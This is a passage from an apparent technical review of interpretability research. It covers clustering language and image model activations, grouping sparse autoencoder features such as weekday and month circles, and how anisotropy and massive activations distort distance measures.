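| k-means, two stages | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
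| Agglomerative, two stages | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.80 |

The agglomerative method scored higher than k-means whenever the methods had to group different nouns. Liétard and colleagues concluded that BERT's representations do not form the nearly spherical groups that k-means assumes. The scores are compatible with this, but most of the differences are only 0.02 to 0.04, and the two methods differ in more than the cluster shapes they suit. K-means had a fixed number of clusters, 1,872 when it grouped different nouns, while the agglomerative method could create as many as its threshold allowed. K-means had the best score on all concepts when it treated each noun separately. That approach can't find synonyms, but it does well on this measure because 88% of the concepts in the data have only one noun.

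The researchers also inspected groups of nouns from the two-stage agglomerative method. Of 50 groups with two nouns, 42% were synonyms, 24% were near-synonyms, 26% were merely related, like "man" and "woman", and 8% were unrelated. So 92% of these pairs would count as meaningful by a loose standard like that of Dalvi and colleagues, but only the synonyms would count by the standard of the task.

### Explaining single predictions

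Latent Concept Attribution (LACOAT), the method in *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models*, uses clusters to explain why a classifier gave a particular answer. It works in four steps:

1. Cluster the activations of words from the training data with Ward's method, using 400 or 600 clusters depending on the task.
2. For a new input, find the tokens that contributed most to the prediction. The researchers used integrated gradients, which adds up the effect of each token as the input changes from a blank baseline to its actual value.
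3. Assign those tokens to clusters with a logistic regression classifier.
4. Show the members of the clusters to the user, with a summary written by ChatGPT.

The first step drops words that occur fewer than five times and keeps at most 20 randomly chosen contexts of each remaining word, on the assumption that a word has no more than 20 facets. The cap stops common words from dominating the data, but it can miss rare uses. If a word has a particular sense in 2% of its occurrences, the 20 contexts have a 67% chance of not including that sense. A later input that uses the word in that sense would then get an explanation from another cluster.

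The third step also introduces errors. In BERT's last layer, the classifier assigned 84% of held-out tokens to the same cluster as Ward's method in a part-of-speech task, and 68% in sentiment classification. That cluster was among the classifier's top five predictions for 99% and 94% of tokens, respectively. The researchers attributed the errors to clusters lying close together in the last layer. The same errors would occur if many cluster boundaries cut through continuous regions, because neighbouring clusters would then differ little.

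Fine-tuning a model, or training it further on a specific task, can change what its clusters contain. In a BERT model fine-tuned to tag parts of speech, 87% of the last-layer clusters matched a single tag, compared with 30% in the original BERT study. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different texts and settings, but the large difference suggests that a fine-tuned model's clusters largely reflect its task.

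To test whether the clusters affect the predictions, the researchers took the cluster that LACOAT had identified as most important and subtracted its mean from the vector that a RoBERTa model, a close relative of BERT, uses to classify the input. This changed 44% of predictions in sentiment classification, 46% in toxicity detection and 9% in a task about whether one sentence follows from another. Subtracting random vectors of the same length changed fewer than 1%.

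The random vectors are a weak comparison, though. In 768 dimensions, a random vector typically has only about 3.6% of its length along any given direction, so it hardly moves the activation towards another class. But in the sentiment model, 95% of last-layer clusters came almost entirely from reviews of one class, so subtracting the mean of nearly any positive cluster should make a positive review look less positive. The result shows that the cluster means carry information that the classifier uses. Testing whether the specific concept matters would require a comparison with other clusters of the same class.

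Annotators found the clusters helpful for understanding 44 of 50 predictions. They found ChatGPT's summaries helpful for only 17, including one of the 22 wrong predictions.

### Clusters against learned codebooks

*Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (Garg, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses LACOAT as a baseline for a method based on vector quantisation. The method replaces each lower-layer activation with one of 400 codebook vectors, and a decoder then predicts the activations of a higher layer. The aim is to capture what persists between layers instead of analysing each layer alone. The decoder also sees the original lower-layer activations, so accurate predictions do not show that the codebook contains all the relevant information.

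The codebook works much like k-means. Its vectors start at k-means centroids. During training, an encoder modifies each activation, and the method assigns the result to one of the five nearest codebook vectors, usually a close one. Each codebook vector moves towards the running mean of the activations assigned to it. After training, the method assigns each activation to the nearest vector. Apart from the encoder's changes, these are the assignment and update steps of k-means, so the codebook also tends to produce round groups.

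In the main test, Garg and colleagues took the centroid or codebook vector for the most important token in a sentence and removed that vector's direction from the vector for the whole sentence. They then measured how much less accurate a separate classifier was on the changed vector. The table gives this drop as a percentage of the original accuracy.

| Model | Movie reviews, clusters | Movie reviews, codebook | Toxicity, clusters | Toxicity, codebook | News topics, clusters | News topics, codebook |
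|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 28.6 | 93.2 | 38.3 | 32.8 | 46.7 | 86.4 |
| BERT | 6.0 | 35.6 | 15.8 | 18.0 | 10.5 | 13.0 |
| Llama-2-7B | 14.1 | 13.3 | 7.5 | 5.9 | 4.7 | 1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 22.8 | 30.0 | 23.6 | 30.1 | 15.0 | 15.1 |

The cross-layer codebook caused a larger fall than clustering in eight of the twelve settings, but clustering caused the larger fall in all three Llama settings. Some of the differences are smaller than the variation between training runs. Among all five methods in the study, which also included a single-layer codebook and two kinds of SAE, the cross-layer codebook came first in five settings and clustering in three. Llama 2 dates from 2023 and Qwen2.5 from 2024, and the versions tested are small, so the results are weak evidence about the largest models of 2026.

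Removing the codebook direction reduced the RoBERTa movie classifier's accuracy to 5.9%, which means it now gave the opposite answer for most reviews. If the procedure had merely erased the sentiment of a review, accuracy should have fallen to about 50%, the level expected from guessing between two classes.

A shared offset in the activations could explain this. In a simple example, every vector has a first coordinate of 10, and the second coordinate is positive for good reviews and negative for bad ones. A good review is at (10, 1), and the codebook vector for its most important word is at (10, 2). Removing the direction of the codebook vector from the review leaves about (0.2, −1.0), so the good review now looks bad. The offset causes the procedure to subtract nearly all of the codebook vector, which overshoots because the word is more positive than the review. A large fall in accuracy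 can therefore come from the geometry of the test as well as from the importance of the concept. The same geometry may put SAEs at a disadvantage, since a single SAE entry describes only part of an activation, while a centroid includes everything its members share. On Llama and Qwen, removing the directions of the ten most active SAE entries hardly reduced accuracy.

As a control, Garg and colleagues removed codebook vectors that belonged to other tokens. In eight of nine settings, this did less damage than removing the selected vector. But for RoBERTa on news topics, accuracy was 69% after removing a random direction, 29% after removing another codebook vector and 10% after removing the selected one. Relative to the random direction, removing another codebook vector therefore did about two thirds as much damage as removing the selected one. The control also favoured codebook vectors far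 from the selected one, so it doesn't show how much damage removing a slightly different concept would have done.

The test helps little in choosing K. For RoBERTa on movie reviews, codebooks of 50 to 1,200 vectors all left an accuracy between 6% and 12%. With 400 vectors, the effective number in use was about 139.

A human test gave clearer evidence in favour of the codebook. Fourteen annotators saw word clouds for 19 movie review sentences and guessed which sentiment the model had predicted. They matched the model 78% of the time with word clouds from the codebook and 54% with those from LACOAT's clusters, barely above the 50% expected by chance. The study was small and covered a single task, but it tested whether the explanations helped people tell what the model had predicted, which is what they are meant to do.

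### Images

Clustering activations from image models requires choosing how to handle position. A unit in a convolutional layer applies the same filter at every position, so it produces a grid of values for each image instead of one number. If a researcher clustered the full grids, an image with a dog on the left and an image with a dog on the right could end up in different groups.

Bäuerle, Jönsson and Ropinski (2022), in *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)*, considered several ways to summarise the grid of values a unit produces for an image. If a unit has values of 8, 0, 0 and 0 for one image and 2, 2, 2 and 2 for another, the means are both 2 but the maxima are 8 and 2. Clustering by the mean, which reflects how much of a feature is present, therefore treats the two images as equal, while clustering by the maximum distinguishes them by the feature's peak strength. Adding the standard deviation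 to the mean also separates a strong feature in one place from a weak one everywhere.

They then divided each unit's values by its largest absolute value over all images, so that units with a wide range would not dominate the distances. This preserves zero, which means the feature is absent. However, a single unusual image can set the scale. If a unit normally ranges from 0 to 1 but reaches 10 once, its ordinary differences shrink by a factor of ten, and their contribution to squared distances shrinks by a factor of a hundred.

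Bäuerle and colleagues used HDBSCAN with Euclidean distance for the clustering, partly because HDBSCAN needs few settings and can handle noise. One group contained sulphur butterflies, and the groups for these butterflies were similar in two image models, Inception V3 and ResNet50.

In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) looked for directions in activation space more than for groups of images. They used a ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and averaged each unit's grid in an early layer of 256 units. They then ran k-means with cosine similarity, which compares the directions of activations and ignores their lengths, and each centroid gave one direction. For the four words from the French contract and the computer program, this clustering would produce one group per document.

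To score a direction, the researchers took the five images that activated it most and measured how similar they looked, using a separate neural network trained to compare images. The k-means directions scored higher on average than single neurons or directions from principal component analysis, other standard decompositions and an SAE. Setting K to 128, 256 or 512 made little difference. The score is only a rough substitute for human judgement. When the researchers used the same similarity measure to predict human choices in an earlier experiment, it reached at most 0.71 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The measure worked best in early layers, so they studied an early layer, and the result may not extend to later layers with more abstract features.

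In another test, Klindt and colleagues measured how well the images that most activated a direction predicted which of two new images would activate it more. The k-means directions again did better than neurons. Their advantage was largest when images were compared only by average colour, and smaller when they were compared by class.

These tests can give high scores when the images do not form separate groups. If a layer represented redness on a continuous scale, the five reddest images would look alike, and redness would predict the activation of new images well, even with no gap between red images and the rest. So the experiments support k-means as a way to find interpretable directions, but they provide much less evidence that the activations form clusters.

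It is also unclear how much the directions depend on training. When Klindt and colleagues repeated the analysis on untrained networks with random weights, the k-means directions were already more interpretable than the neurons.

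## Grouping the features themselves

A cluster of activations mixes everything that its members have in common. An SAE separates that mixture into dictionary entries, but it often spreads a single concept over many of them. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) identified 77 entries that respond to the names of months in an SAE for the language model Mistral-7B. Someone who inspected only one of them would see a fragment of the concept. Researchers cluster the entries to reassemble such concepts and to get an overview of dictionaries with thousands or millions of entries.

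The fragments tend to become narrower as the dictionary grows. In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with 3,072, 6,144 and 9,216 entries on embeddings of scientific abstracts, then matched each entry of a larger dictionary to the entry of a smaller one with the most similar decoder direction. In feature splitting, several entries of the larger dictionary divide up the topic of one entry in the smaller dictionary. For example, separate entries for spiral and elliptical galaxies might replace a single entry for galaxies. They distinguish this from a feature family, which is a broad parent entry and several more specialised children within a single SAE. In a family, the entry for galaxies would still exist and would usually fire along with the narrower ones.

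### Direction and co-activation

Comparing decoder directions by their cosine requires only the SAE's weights. Measuring co-activation means running the model on a large amount of text and counting how often two entries fire on the same inputs.

There are several ways to turn the counts into a similarity. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, compared five, including the phi coefficient, which is the correlation between two on/off variables. If entry A fires on a share p_A of the inputs, entry B on a share p_B, and both on a share p_AB, then

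φ = (p_AB − p_A p_B) / √(p_A(1 − p_A) p_B(1 − p_B))

Jaccard similarity is the share of inputs with both entries among the inputs with at least one. The overlap coefficient divides p_AB by the share of the rarer entry, and simple matching counts all inputs on which the entries agree, including those where neither fires. An artificial example shows how much the choice matters:

| Pair of entries | A fires | B fires | Both fire | φ | Jaccard | Overlap | Simple matching |
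|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| unrelated | 10% | 10% | 1% | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.82 |
| often together | 10% | 10% | 5% | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| parent and child | 10% | 1% | 1% | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| never together | 10% | 10% | 0% | −0.11 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.80 |

Simple matching is high for every pair because most entries are inactive most of the time. The overlap coefficient is best at detecting parent-child pairs. None of the four measures gives a strong signal when rare entries exclude each other. If two entries each fire on 0.1% of inputs and never together, φ is only −0.001, almost the same as the 0 expected for unrelated entries.

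How much text counts as one input also matters. Entries for Monday and Tuesday never fire together on a single token, because no word names both days. They often fire in the same passage of a few hundred tokens, though, since texts that mention one weekday tend to mention others.

Grouping features by decoder direction can give different results from grouping them by co-activation. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways for an SAE to represent a concept that varies along a curve or surface. In capture, a few features act as coordinates for the whole concept. They fire together, but their directions may be nearly orthogonal, in which case cosine similarity would miss the group. In shattering, each feature covers its own stretch of the curve. Neighbouring features may have similar directions, but they rarely fire together, so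 ordinary co-activation would miss the group.

### Seven directions round a circle

Suppose an SAE represents the days of the week with seven decoder directions of length 1, evenly spaced around a circle. The directions span a single plane and clearly belong together, but they sum to zero. The squared length of their sum equals 7 (from each direction's dot product with itself) plus 42 times the average cosine between different directions. Since this total is zero, the average cosine is −1/6. By this measure, the seven directions are less similar than seven random ones, whose average cosine would be about 0.

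k-means does badly here because it measures distances from the centroid. All seven directions lie at distance 1 from their centroid, so together they contribute 7 to the objective J. Seven mutually perpendicular directions, which have nothing to do with each other, would contribute only 6. The k-means objective therefore rates the unrelated directions as the tighter cluster.

Adding the months makes the problem worse. If the twelve month directions are evenly spaced round a circle in a second plane, perpendicular to the first, their centroid is also zero. The correct partition into days and months then puts both centroids at zero, and J is 19. Grouping six neighbouring months with three neighbouring days, and putting the rest in the other cluster, lowers J to 14.8.

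A graph-based method can find both groups because it compares only neighbours. Adjacent days have a cosine of 0.62, while days and months have a cosine of 0. If we link all pairs with a cosine of at least 0.5, the seven days form a ring, the twelve months form another, and no link connects them. This works only if neighbouring directions are close enough together. Five directions evenly spaced around a circle have neighbouring cosines of 0.31, so the same threshold would leave all five separate.

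k-subspace clustering, a relative of k-means, replaces each centroid with a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional subspace. It alternates between assigning every direction to the nearest subspace and refitting each subspace to its members. With two planes, the correct partition of the days and months has an error of exactly zero, and the spacing of the directions doesn't matter. But small groups can fit a subspace trivially. Any two directions lie in a common plane, so a perfect fit to a pair of entries is no evidence that they belong together.

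### Circles for days, months and years

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) used clustering to look for features that need more than one dimension. They expected an SAE to cover a circular feature with many directions. Two directions could span the circle's plane, but both would usually have to be active, which the sparsity penalty discourages. With many directions around the circle, the SAE can represent each point using only one or a few of them, and neighbouring directions are similar enough for a graph to connect them.

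The method worked on artificial data. The researchers placed points on two circles in perpendicular planes of a ten-dimensional space, trained an SAE with 64 entries, and applied spectral clustering to the decoder directions. The two clusters matched the two planes.

They then used spectral clustering to sort about 25,000 entries from layer 7 of GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model, into 1,000 clusters. To isolate what each cluster contributes, they rebuilt the activations using only that cluster's entries and projected the result onto planes given by its principal components. They inspected about 500 clusters by eye and found three circles, in which days of the week, months of the year and years of the 20th century appeared in order. The circles were usually in the second and third principal components. The first component reflected how strongly the feature was present, so the full shape resembled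 a cone.

To judge whether such a shape really needs two dimensions, Engels and colleagues defined two indices.

- The *separability index* measures how much one coordinate tells us about the other (their mutual information), after rotating the plane to make this as small as possible. It is 0 if some rotation makes the coordinates independent, in which case the shape is just a combination of two one-dimensional features.
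- The *mixture index* is the largest share of points that fit in a narrow band around any straight line. The points in the band must lie closer to the line than 10% of the root-mean-square distance of all points. A high value suggests that the cluster combines features that are active at different times.

A Gaussian cloud has a mixture index of only 8%, but its separability index is 0. Two features that are each active half the time and never fire together have a mixture index of at least 50%. Points spread evenly around a circle have a mixture index of about 22%, and no rotation makes their coordinates independent, so a circle does fairly well on both indices.

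The researchers averaged each index over several planes and ranked the 1,000 clusters by separability multiplied by one minus the mixture index. Days ranked 9th, years 15th and months 28th. These high ranks show that the circles are unusual, but the result is weaker than one from a blind search because the researchers had already found the circles by eye. The ranking also depends on how the indices are combined, and months fell to 105th under another reasonable rule.

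The Mistral-7B SAE had 65,536 entries, too many for spectral clustering to be practical. The researchers linked each entry to the two with the most similar directions, removed links with a cosine below 0.5, and treated every connected set as a cluster. This gave about 2,700 clusters of 2 to 1,000 entries. They inspected roughly 2,000 and found the days and months again, but no other obviously irreducible features. The days formed a cluster only at intermediate thresholds, because low thresholds merged all the entries and high ones separated them all.

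It is unclear why so few circles turned up. Engels and colleagues suggest that they may have failed to interpret some of the high-scoring clusters, that most such features may have more than two dimensions, that the clustering may be too weak, or that there may not be many to find.

The evidence for the weekday cluster goes beyond its shape. Mistral-7B solved 31 of 49 problems such as naming the day two days after Monday. In these problems, the researchers moved the starting day to another day's position in the plane found by clustering, and set the rest of the activation to its average. The model's score for the original answer was then on average 2.01 lower than its score for the answer that fits the new day. A plane fitted directly to activations from these problems did only slightly better, with a gap of 2.58. But GPT-2 solved only 8 of the 49 problems despite its weekday circle, so finding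 a circle does not show that a model can calculate with it.

### Features that fire together

Li and colleagues tested whether entries that fire together also have similar directions, which would let either signal replace the other. They used an SAE with about 16,000 entries for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, a small language model from Google. They ran 50,000 documents through the model in blocks of 256 tokens and counted two entries as co-occurring if both fired in the same block. Then they applied spectral clustering to the entries twice, once using co-occurrence and once using the cosine between decoder directions.

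The two clusterings agreed far more than expected by chance. Their agreement was 954 standard deviations above the average agreement after the researchers shuffled the labels of the direction-based clusters. A classifier also predicted an entry's co-occurrence cluster from its decoder direction, with an accuracy 74 standard deviations above the result for random directions. Of the five co-occurrence measures, φ matched the directions best. The link between co-occurrence and direction was weaker in layer 0 of the model.

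These figures show that the link is not due to chance, but they do not measure its strength, because with 16,000 entries even a weak association can lie many standard deviations from chance. The clusters were also very broad. With two clusters, one fired mainly on code and mathematics and the other on English text. With three, the English cluster split into short messages and dialogue, and scientific papers. Entries that share a topic may therefore lie in the same general region without the two signals agreeing about which ten or twenty entries make up a concept.

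The researchers also looked for finer-scale structure. If a consistent direction led from countries to their capitals, the differences between the relevant decoder directions should form a cluster. Running k-means on such differences produced mostly noise. In the model's activations for known word pairs, irrelevant properties such as word length caused part of the problem ("Switzerland" is much longer than "Bern"). Removing these properties with linear discriminant analysis made the clusters much clearer, but this method requires labels showing which pairs belong together. Researchers can therefore use it to confirm relations they already suspect, but not to discover new ones.

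### A search for belief states

*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* used clustering to look for a more abstract structure. A model might track something hidden in a text, such as whether the author is writing in the first, second or third person, and assign a probability to each possibility. With three possibilities, these probabilities correspond to a point in a triangle, with certainty at the corners and more doubt toward the middle. A simplex generalizes this triangle to any number of possibilities.

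The study applied k-subspace clustering to the 16,384 decoder directions of an SAE for layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, first with 512 clusters and then with 768. A second neural network fitted a simplex to each promising cluster's contribution to the activations. Thirteen clusters, with 4 to 26 directions each, passed a screening of their shape and went on to detailed tests. When the study assigned directions at random to groups of the same sizes, only three of the random groups passed the same screening.

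A cluster can look like a triangle even when the model doesn't represent any mixture of the three possibilities, because shattering can produce that shape if one entry covers each corner. The main test was therefore whether a point's position in the simplex predicted the model's output better than the best single entry did. It used the probabilities of 50 tokens and looked separately at points near the corners and points in the interior.

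Five of the 13 clusters passed for at least one kind of point, and two of those passed for both. None of the three null clusters passed. In the clearest case, position in the simplex did better than the best single entry for all 50 tokens in both tests. Near the corners, it explained 61% of the variance on average, compared with 54% for the best single entry.

Only one of the five clusters also had support from an intervention, in which the study pushed activations towards a chosen corner and checked whether the generated text matched that corner's description. This cluster, which seemed to represent grammatical person, had the highest score, 0.419. But a null cluster scored 0.358, and the description of the second-person corner did not reliably fit even unmodified text. The grammatical-person cluster's predictive advantage also disappeared in the interior of the triangle, where a mixture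 should matter most. Of the 1,280 clusters in the two runs, 13 looked promising, five passed a predictive test and one had some further support.

The comparison with null clusters is weaker than it looks. If the five passes had been distributed at random among all 16 clusters, there would have been a 29% chance that none of the three null clusters passed. Two of the null clusters also had about 50 entries, nearly twice as many as the largest real cluster, which made passing harder because the best of 50 entries is harder to beat than the best of 20. The study notes that a cluster could pass by combining several overlapping distinctions instead of representing a mixture. Comparing the simplex with the best pair of entries would have tested this more directly, since a position in a triangle consists of two independent numbers.

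### Why one feature takes many directions

An SAE may need a large number of entries for a single feature even if the feature has only a few dimensions. Dalili and Mahdavi proved a lower bound. Let a feature have d dimensions and strength t, let it vary in all d dimensions, and let at most k entries be active for it at once. If k is smaller than d, then reconstructing every value of the feature with an error of at most ε takes at least

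N ≥ C (t/ε)^((d − k)/k)

directions, where C does not depend on ε. As the allowed error shrinks, the number of directions grows without limit.

For a circle with only one active entry at a time, we can calculate the number of directions needed exactly. A point at angle α from the nearest direction has an error of t sin α. Since SAE entries have only positive strengths, N evenly spaced directions leave a largest angle of 180°/N. Keeping the error to 10% therefore takes 32 directions, and keeping it to 1% takes 315. In three dimensions, reducing the error by a factor of ten multiplies the bound by 100 with one active entry, where the exponent is 2, but only by about three with two active entries, where the exponent is 1/2.

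The bound no longer applies once k reaches d. A basis of d directions reconstructs the feature exactly if the strengths can be negative. With positive strengths, three directions 120° apart are enough to reconstruct a circle, because every point lies between two of them.

Even then, using more directions may lower the training loss. If the sparsity penalty is the sum of the strengths of all active entries, a point at distance 1 from the origin, halfway between two perpendicular directions, requires a strength of 0.71 from each, or 1.41 in total. A third direction through that point needs a strength of only 1. Dalili and Mahdavi proved that adding any such intermediate direction lowers the average loss under idealised conditions. The result applies to this penalty and not to SAEs with a hard limit on the number of active entries.

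An experiment on artificial data suggests that a tight hard limit can have a similar effect. Lowering the limit from 64 active entries to 32 raised the number of entries that accounted for 90% of a 16-dimensional feature's reconstruction from about 32 to 647. For four-dimensional features, that number stayed near 8. The SAE also reconstructed the data less accurately with the lower limit, so the extra entries did not improve its accuracy.

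The number of entries in a group is therefore a poor guide to how many subconcepts the feature contains. The boundaries between entries can be arbitrary too. When Engels and colleagues trained an SAE with ten entries on a single circle, the directions spread out around it, and no placement was more natural than another. Bhalla and colleagues point out that this may be one reason two training runs on the same model learn different dictionaries, since each run can divide the same curve in different places.

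### Grouping after training

Bhalla and colleagues tested how well the fragments can be put back together in Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B. They trained five types of SAE on layer 19 and measured how many entries it took to reconstruct concepts such as temperature, colours and years. Accuracy kept improving as they used more entries, well beyond the number of dimensions each concept occupies. The SAEs therefore spread each concept over many partly redundant entries that overlapped along its curve, rather than capturing it with a few coordinates or dividing it cleanly. The researchers call this dilution.

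To group the entries, they used the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe interacting magnets. It treats each entry as on or off and estimates a coupling for every pair while accounting for all other entries. If there were only two entries, the coupling would be

¼ log( p_both p_neither / (p_only A p_only B) )

This coupling is zero for independent entries, positive for entries that make each other more likely to fire, and strongly negative for entries that exclude each other, however rare they are. Large couplings of either sign can therefore indicate a shared concept, so the method can detect both capture and shattering. However, it needs a lot of data, because two unrelated entries that each fire on 0.1% of tokens would fire together only about once in a million tokens. Detecting that a pair never fires together therefore takes several million tokens.

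The method recovered the correct groups on artificial data with 48 known curves and surfaces. For Llama, the researchers took the three most relevant entries for each of three concepts (colours, days and temperature) and compared five measures of similarity. Ising couplings and conditional co-activation, the probability that one entry fires when another does, separated the concepts most clearly. Decoder cosine similarity and the correlation between activation strengths did not separate them.

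This seems to conflict with the earlier discovery of weekday circles from decoder directions, but the two results come from different models and SAEs and use different requirements for a group. Bhalla and colleagues looked for high similarity between all members of a group, whereas a graph needs only a chain of similar neighbours. Three weekdays from different parts of the circle can have negative cosines with one another but may still be connected through the days between them. The comparison, with only nine entries, shows that cosine can fail as a pairwise measure, but not that every method based on directions will fail.

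The researchers then applied their method to a full dictionary without specifying which concepts to look for. It found groups for temperature, colours and political bias, as well as one they had not known about, for degrees of measurement error and imprecision in scientific texts. They still describe grouping after training as "possible but unreliable". One reason is that many entries respond to more than one part of a concept. On the curve for years, some entries followed the decade, while others followed the last digit and fired for one year in every ten. An entry that fires for 1914, 1924 and 1934 co-activates with the entries for all three decades, so its co-activations don't reveal a simple order. Dilution adds to the problem, because redundant entries tend to fire with some of their neighbours and not with others. Any grouping method is also limited by how well the SAE has divided up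 the concept.

Dalili and Mahdavi train an SAE whose entries already come in groups, which avoids the later grouping step. In their version for GPT-2, each group has six directions that switch on and off together, and the sparsity limit applies to the groups. They tested whether a classifier could tell which member of a family, such as which weekday, a text mentioned. The classifier was right 86% of the time using one group, compared with 69% using up to six entries of the best ordinary SAE. However, the reconstructions preserved slightly less of the model's performance (98.7% against 99.7%), and automatically written descriptions predicted the activity of groups less well than that of ordinary entries.

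## Uneven scales and the choice of distance

Nearly every method described so far compares vectors by Euclidean distance or cosine similarity. Both measures can give misleading results when activations spread very unevenly, which researchers call anisotropy. Anisotropy has two parts that cause different problems. The first is a shared offset, a large vector common to all activations. The second is uneven variance, where activations differ far more along a few directions than along all the others.

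### A shared offset

Suppose the offset m has length 10, and two activations differ from it by unit vectors a and b, at right angles to each other and to m. Their cosine is

cos(m + a, m + b) = 100 / (√101 × √101) = 0.99

Once we subtract m, the cosine is 0. The Euclidean distance is 1.41 both before and after, because the offset cancels when we subtract one activation from the other. The k-means objective depends only on differences between points and centroids, so an offset of any size leaves the clusters unchanged.

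An offset can also change which pairs have the highest cosine. If the offset m is much longer than a and b, one minus the cosine is roughly ‖a − b‖²/(2‖m‖²), so cosine ranks pairs almost exactly as Euclidean distance does. In the example with the French contract and the computer program, the two contract words have a cosine of 1, and the first contract word has a cosine of 0.990 with the first program word. Giving all four words a third coordinate of 10 changes these values to 0.991 and 0.999, so by cosine the first contract word is now closer to the first program word than to the other contract word.

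The usual remedy is centring, which subtracts the mean of the data from every point. In this example, centring does not restore the grouping by document. The mean contains the average amount of French, legal text and code as well as the offset, so centring moves the origin from "no feature present" to "an average word". The activations of a weakly French word and a strongly French word can then point in opposite directions. After centring, the two contract words have a cosine of −0.93, while the first contract word and the first program word have a cosine of 0.95. Cosine on centred data compares how activations deviate from the average, and activations that deviate in similar ways may not contain the same features.

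### A few coordinates with most of the variance

Centring does not correct uneven variance. If one of 4,096 activation coordinates has variance 1,000 and the other 4,095 have variance 0.1 each, the variances sum to 1,409.5. The expected squared distance between two random points is twice that sum, so the high-variance coordinate accounts for 71% of it.

That figure understates the problem, because clustering depends on which points are closer together than others. If the coordinates are independent and Gaussian, each one's contribution to the variance of squared distances between pairs is proportional to the square of its own variance. The large coordinate contributes 1,000², while the others together contribute 4,095 × 0.1², or about 41. The large coordinate accounts for more than 99.99% of the variation, and the others together add nearly the same amount to every squared distance, as is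 typical in high dimensions.

The earlier rule for k-means leads to the same conclusion. Two equal groups that differ only in the small coordinates would have to be more than 50 apart before separating them lowered the objective more than splitting the data in half along the large coordinate, yet each small coordinate has a standard deviation of only 0.32. Using many clusters helps, but many are needed just to divide the large coordinate. If its values are evenly spread, reducing its variance from 1,000 to 0.1 within each slice takes 100 slices, so 1,000 clusters would leave only about ten per slice for everything else.

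In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) looked for both parts of anisotropy in the early language models BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet. In the last layer of XLNet, one coordinate had a mean of 180, while the others averaged about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. A constant coordinate would raise every cosine without affecting which pairs are similar. To find out whether the large coordinates also varied, they removed them and checked how well the new cosines predicted the old ones. Without the most influential coordinate, the new cosines explained 2.8% of the variance of the old ones in the last layer of XLNet and 4.6% in layer 11 of BERT. In layer 11 of GPT-2, the new cosines still explained 97% after one coordinate was removed, but only 35% after three were removed. Euclidean distance gave similar results.

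Timkey and van Schijndel set single coordinates to zero and measured how much a model's predictions changed. The coordinates that dominated the similarities often affected predictions less than other coordinates did, though this mismatch was smaller in BERT. The dominant coordinates correlated strongly with a token's position and with punctuation. Clusters based on them could therefore be stable and still have little to do with meaning.

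The problem is much worse in some models than in others. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, measured the share of variance in the largest coordinate for 19 models, using one vector per text. It was 41% in GPT-2, 15% in Qwen2.5-7B, 3.2% in Mistral-7B and 1.5% in BERT. It was below 1% in nine of the ten models trained specifically to give similar texts similar vectors. Interpretability researchers mostly work with ordinary language models, where the risk is greater. But a dominant coordinate doesn't necessarily hide everything else. Dalvi and colleagues clustered BERT's activations by squared Euclidean distance without rescaling them, and most of their clusters were readable.

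### Where the large values come from

Two related phenomena, outlier dimensions and massive activations, produce such variance. An outlier dimension is a coordinate with unusually large values on many tokens. A massive activation is an enormous value on a few particular tokens, usually the first token of a text or a delimiter. By a common criterion, a value is massive if it is above 100 and more than 1,000 times the median size of the values in the same activation.

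In *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran 5,000 texts through 24 versions of recent open models, and 20 of the 24 met this criterion. The table gives some of their measurements.

| Model | Largest value | Median size in the same activation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 696,320 | 31.2 | 22,300 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 43,008 | 5.94 | 7,200 |
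| Qwen3-32B | 35,328 | 12.4 | 2,800 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1,512 | 0.578 | 2,600 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 956 | 3.42 | 280 |

Models of similar size can have very different peaks. Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-30B-A3B have similar numbers of parameters, but the second is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token. Such models had peaks 14 to 23 times lower than comparable models that use the whole network. Preprocessing that worked on one model therefore may not suit another.

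Massive activations seem to be connected with attention sinks, tokens that receive a lot of attention but carry little meaning. An attention head has to distribute a fixed total of attention, so when it has nothing useful to add, it can direct most of it to the first token, which then contributes almost nothing to the result. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues found in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) that the first token's activation became 1,000 to 10,000 times longer in the middle layers of several models.

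They also proved that one such token is enough to make the activations of a whole text look almost one-dimensional. Let M be the squared length of the first token's activation, R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others, and α the share of R that lies along the first token's direction. The leading direction then has at least the share

(M + αR) / (M + R)

of the total squared length. If a text has 1,000 tokens and the first is 1,000 times as long as each of the others, this share is at least 99.9%, even when α is 0. Centring hardly changes it. In Llama 3 8B, the researchers stopped the first layer's feed-forward block, the part that processes each token separately, from writing to the first token. The first token then stayed within twice the length of the others, and the collapse disappeared. When only a few known tokens cause the problem, leaving them out of the clustering may be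 the cheapest solution.

The cause of the large values inside the network is less settled. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces them to the normalisation and feed-forward weights of one layer. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a single input coordinate of the feed-forward block triggers them once its value is extreme enough, and that an explanation published earlier in 2026 holds for only a few models. The causes of anisotropy in general are also disputed. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence for uneven word frequency, the training objective and the attention mechanism itself as possible causes.

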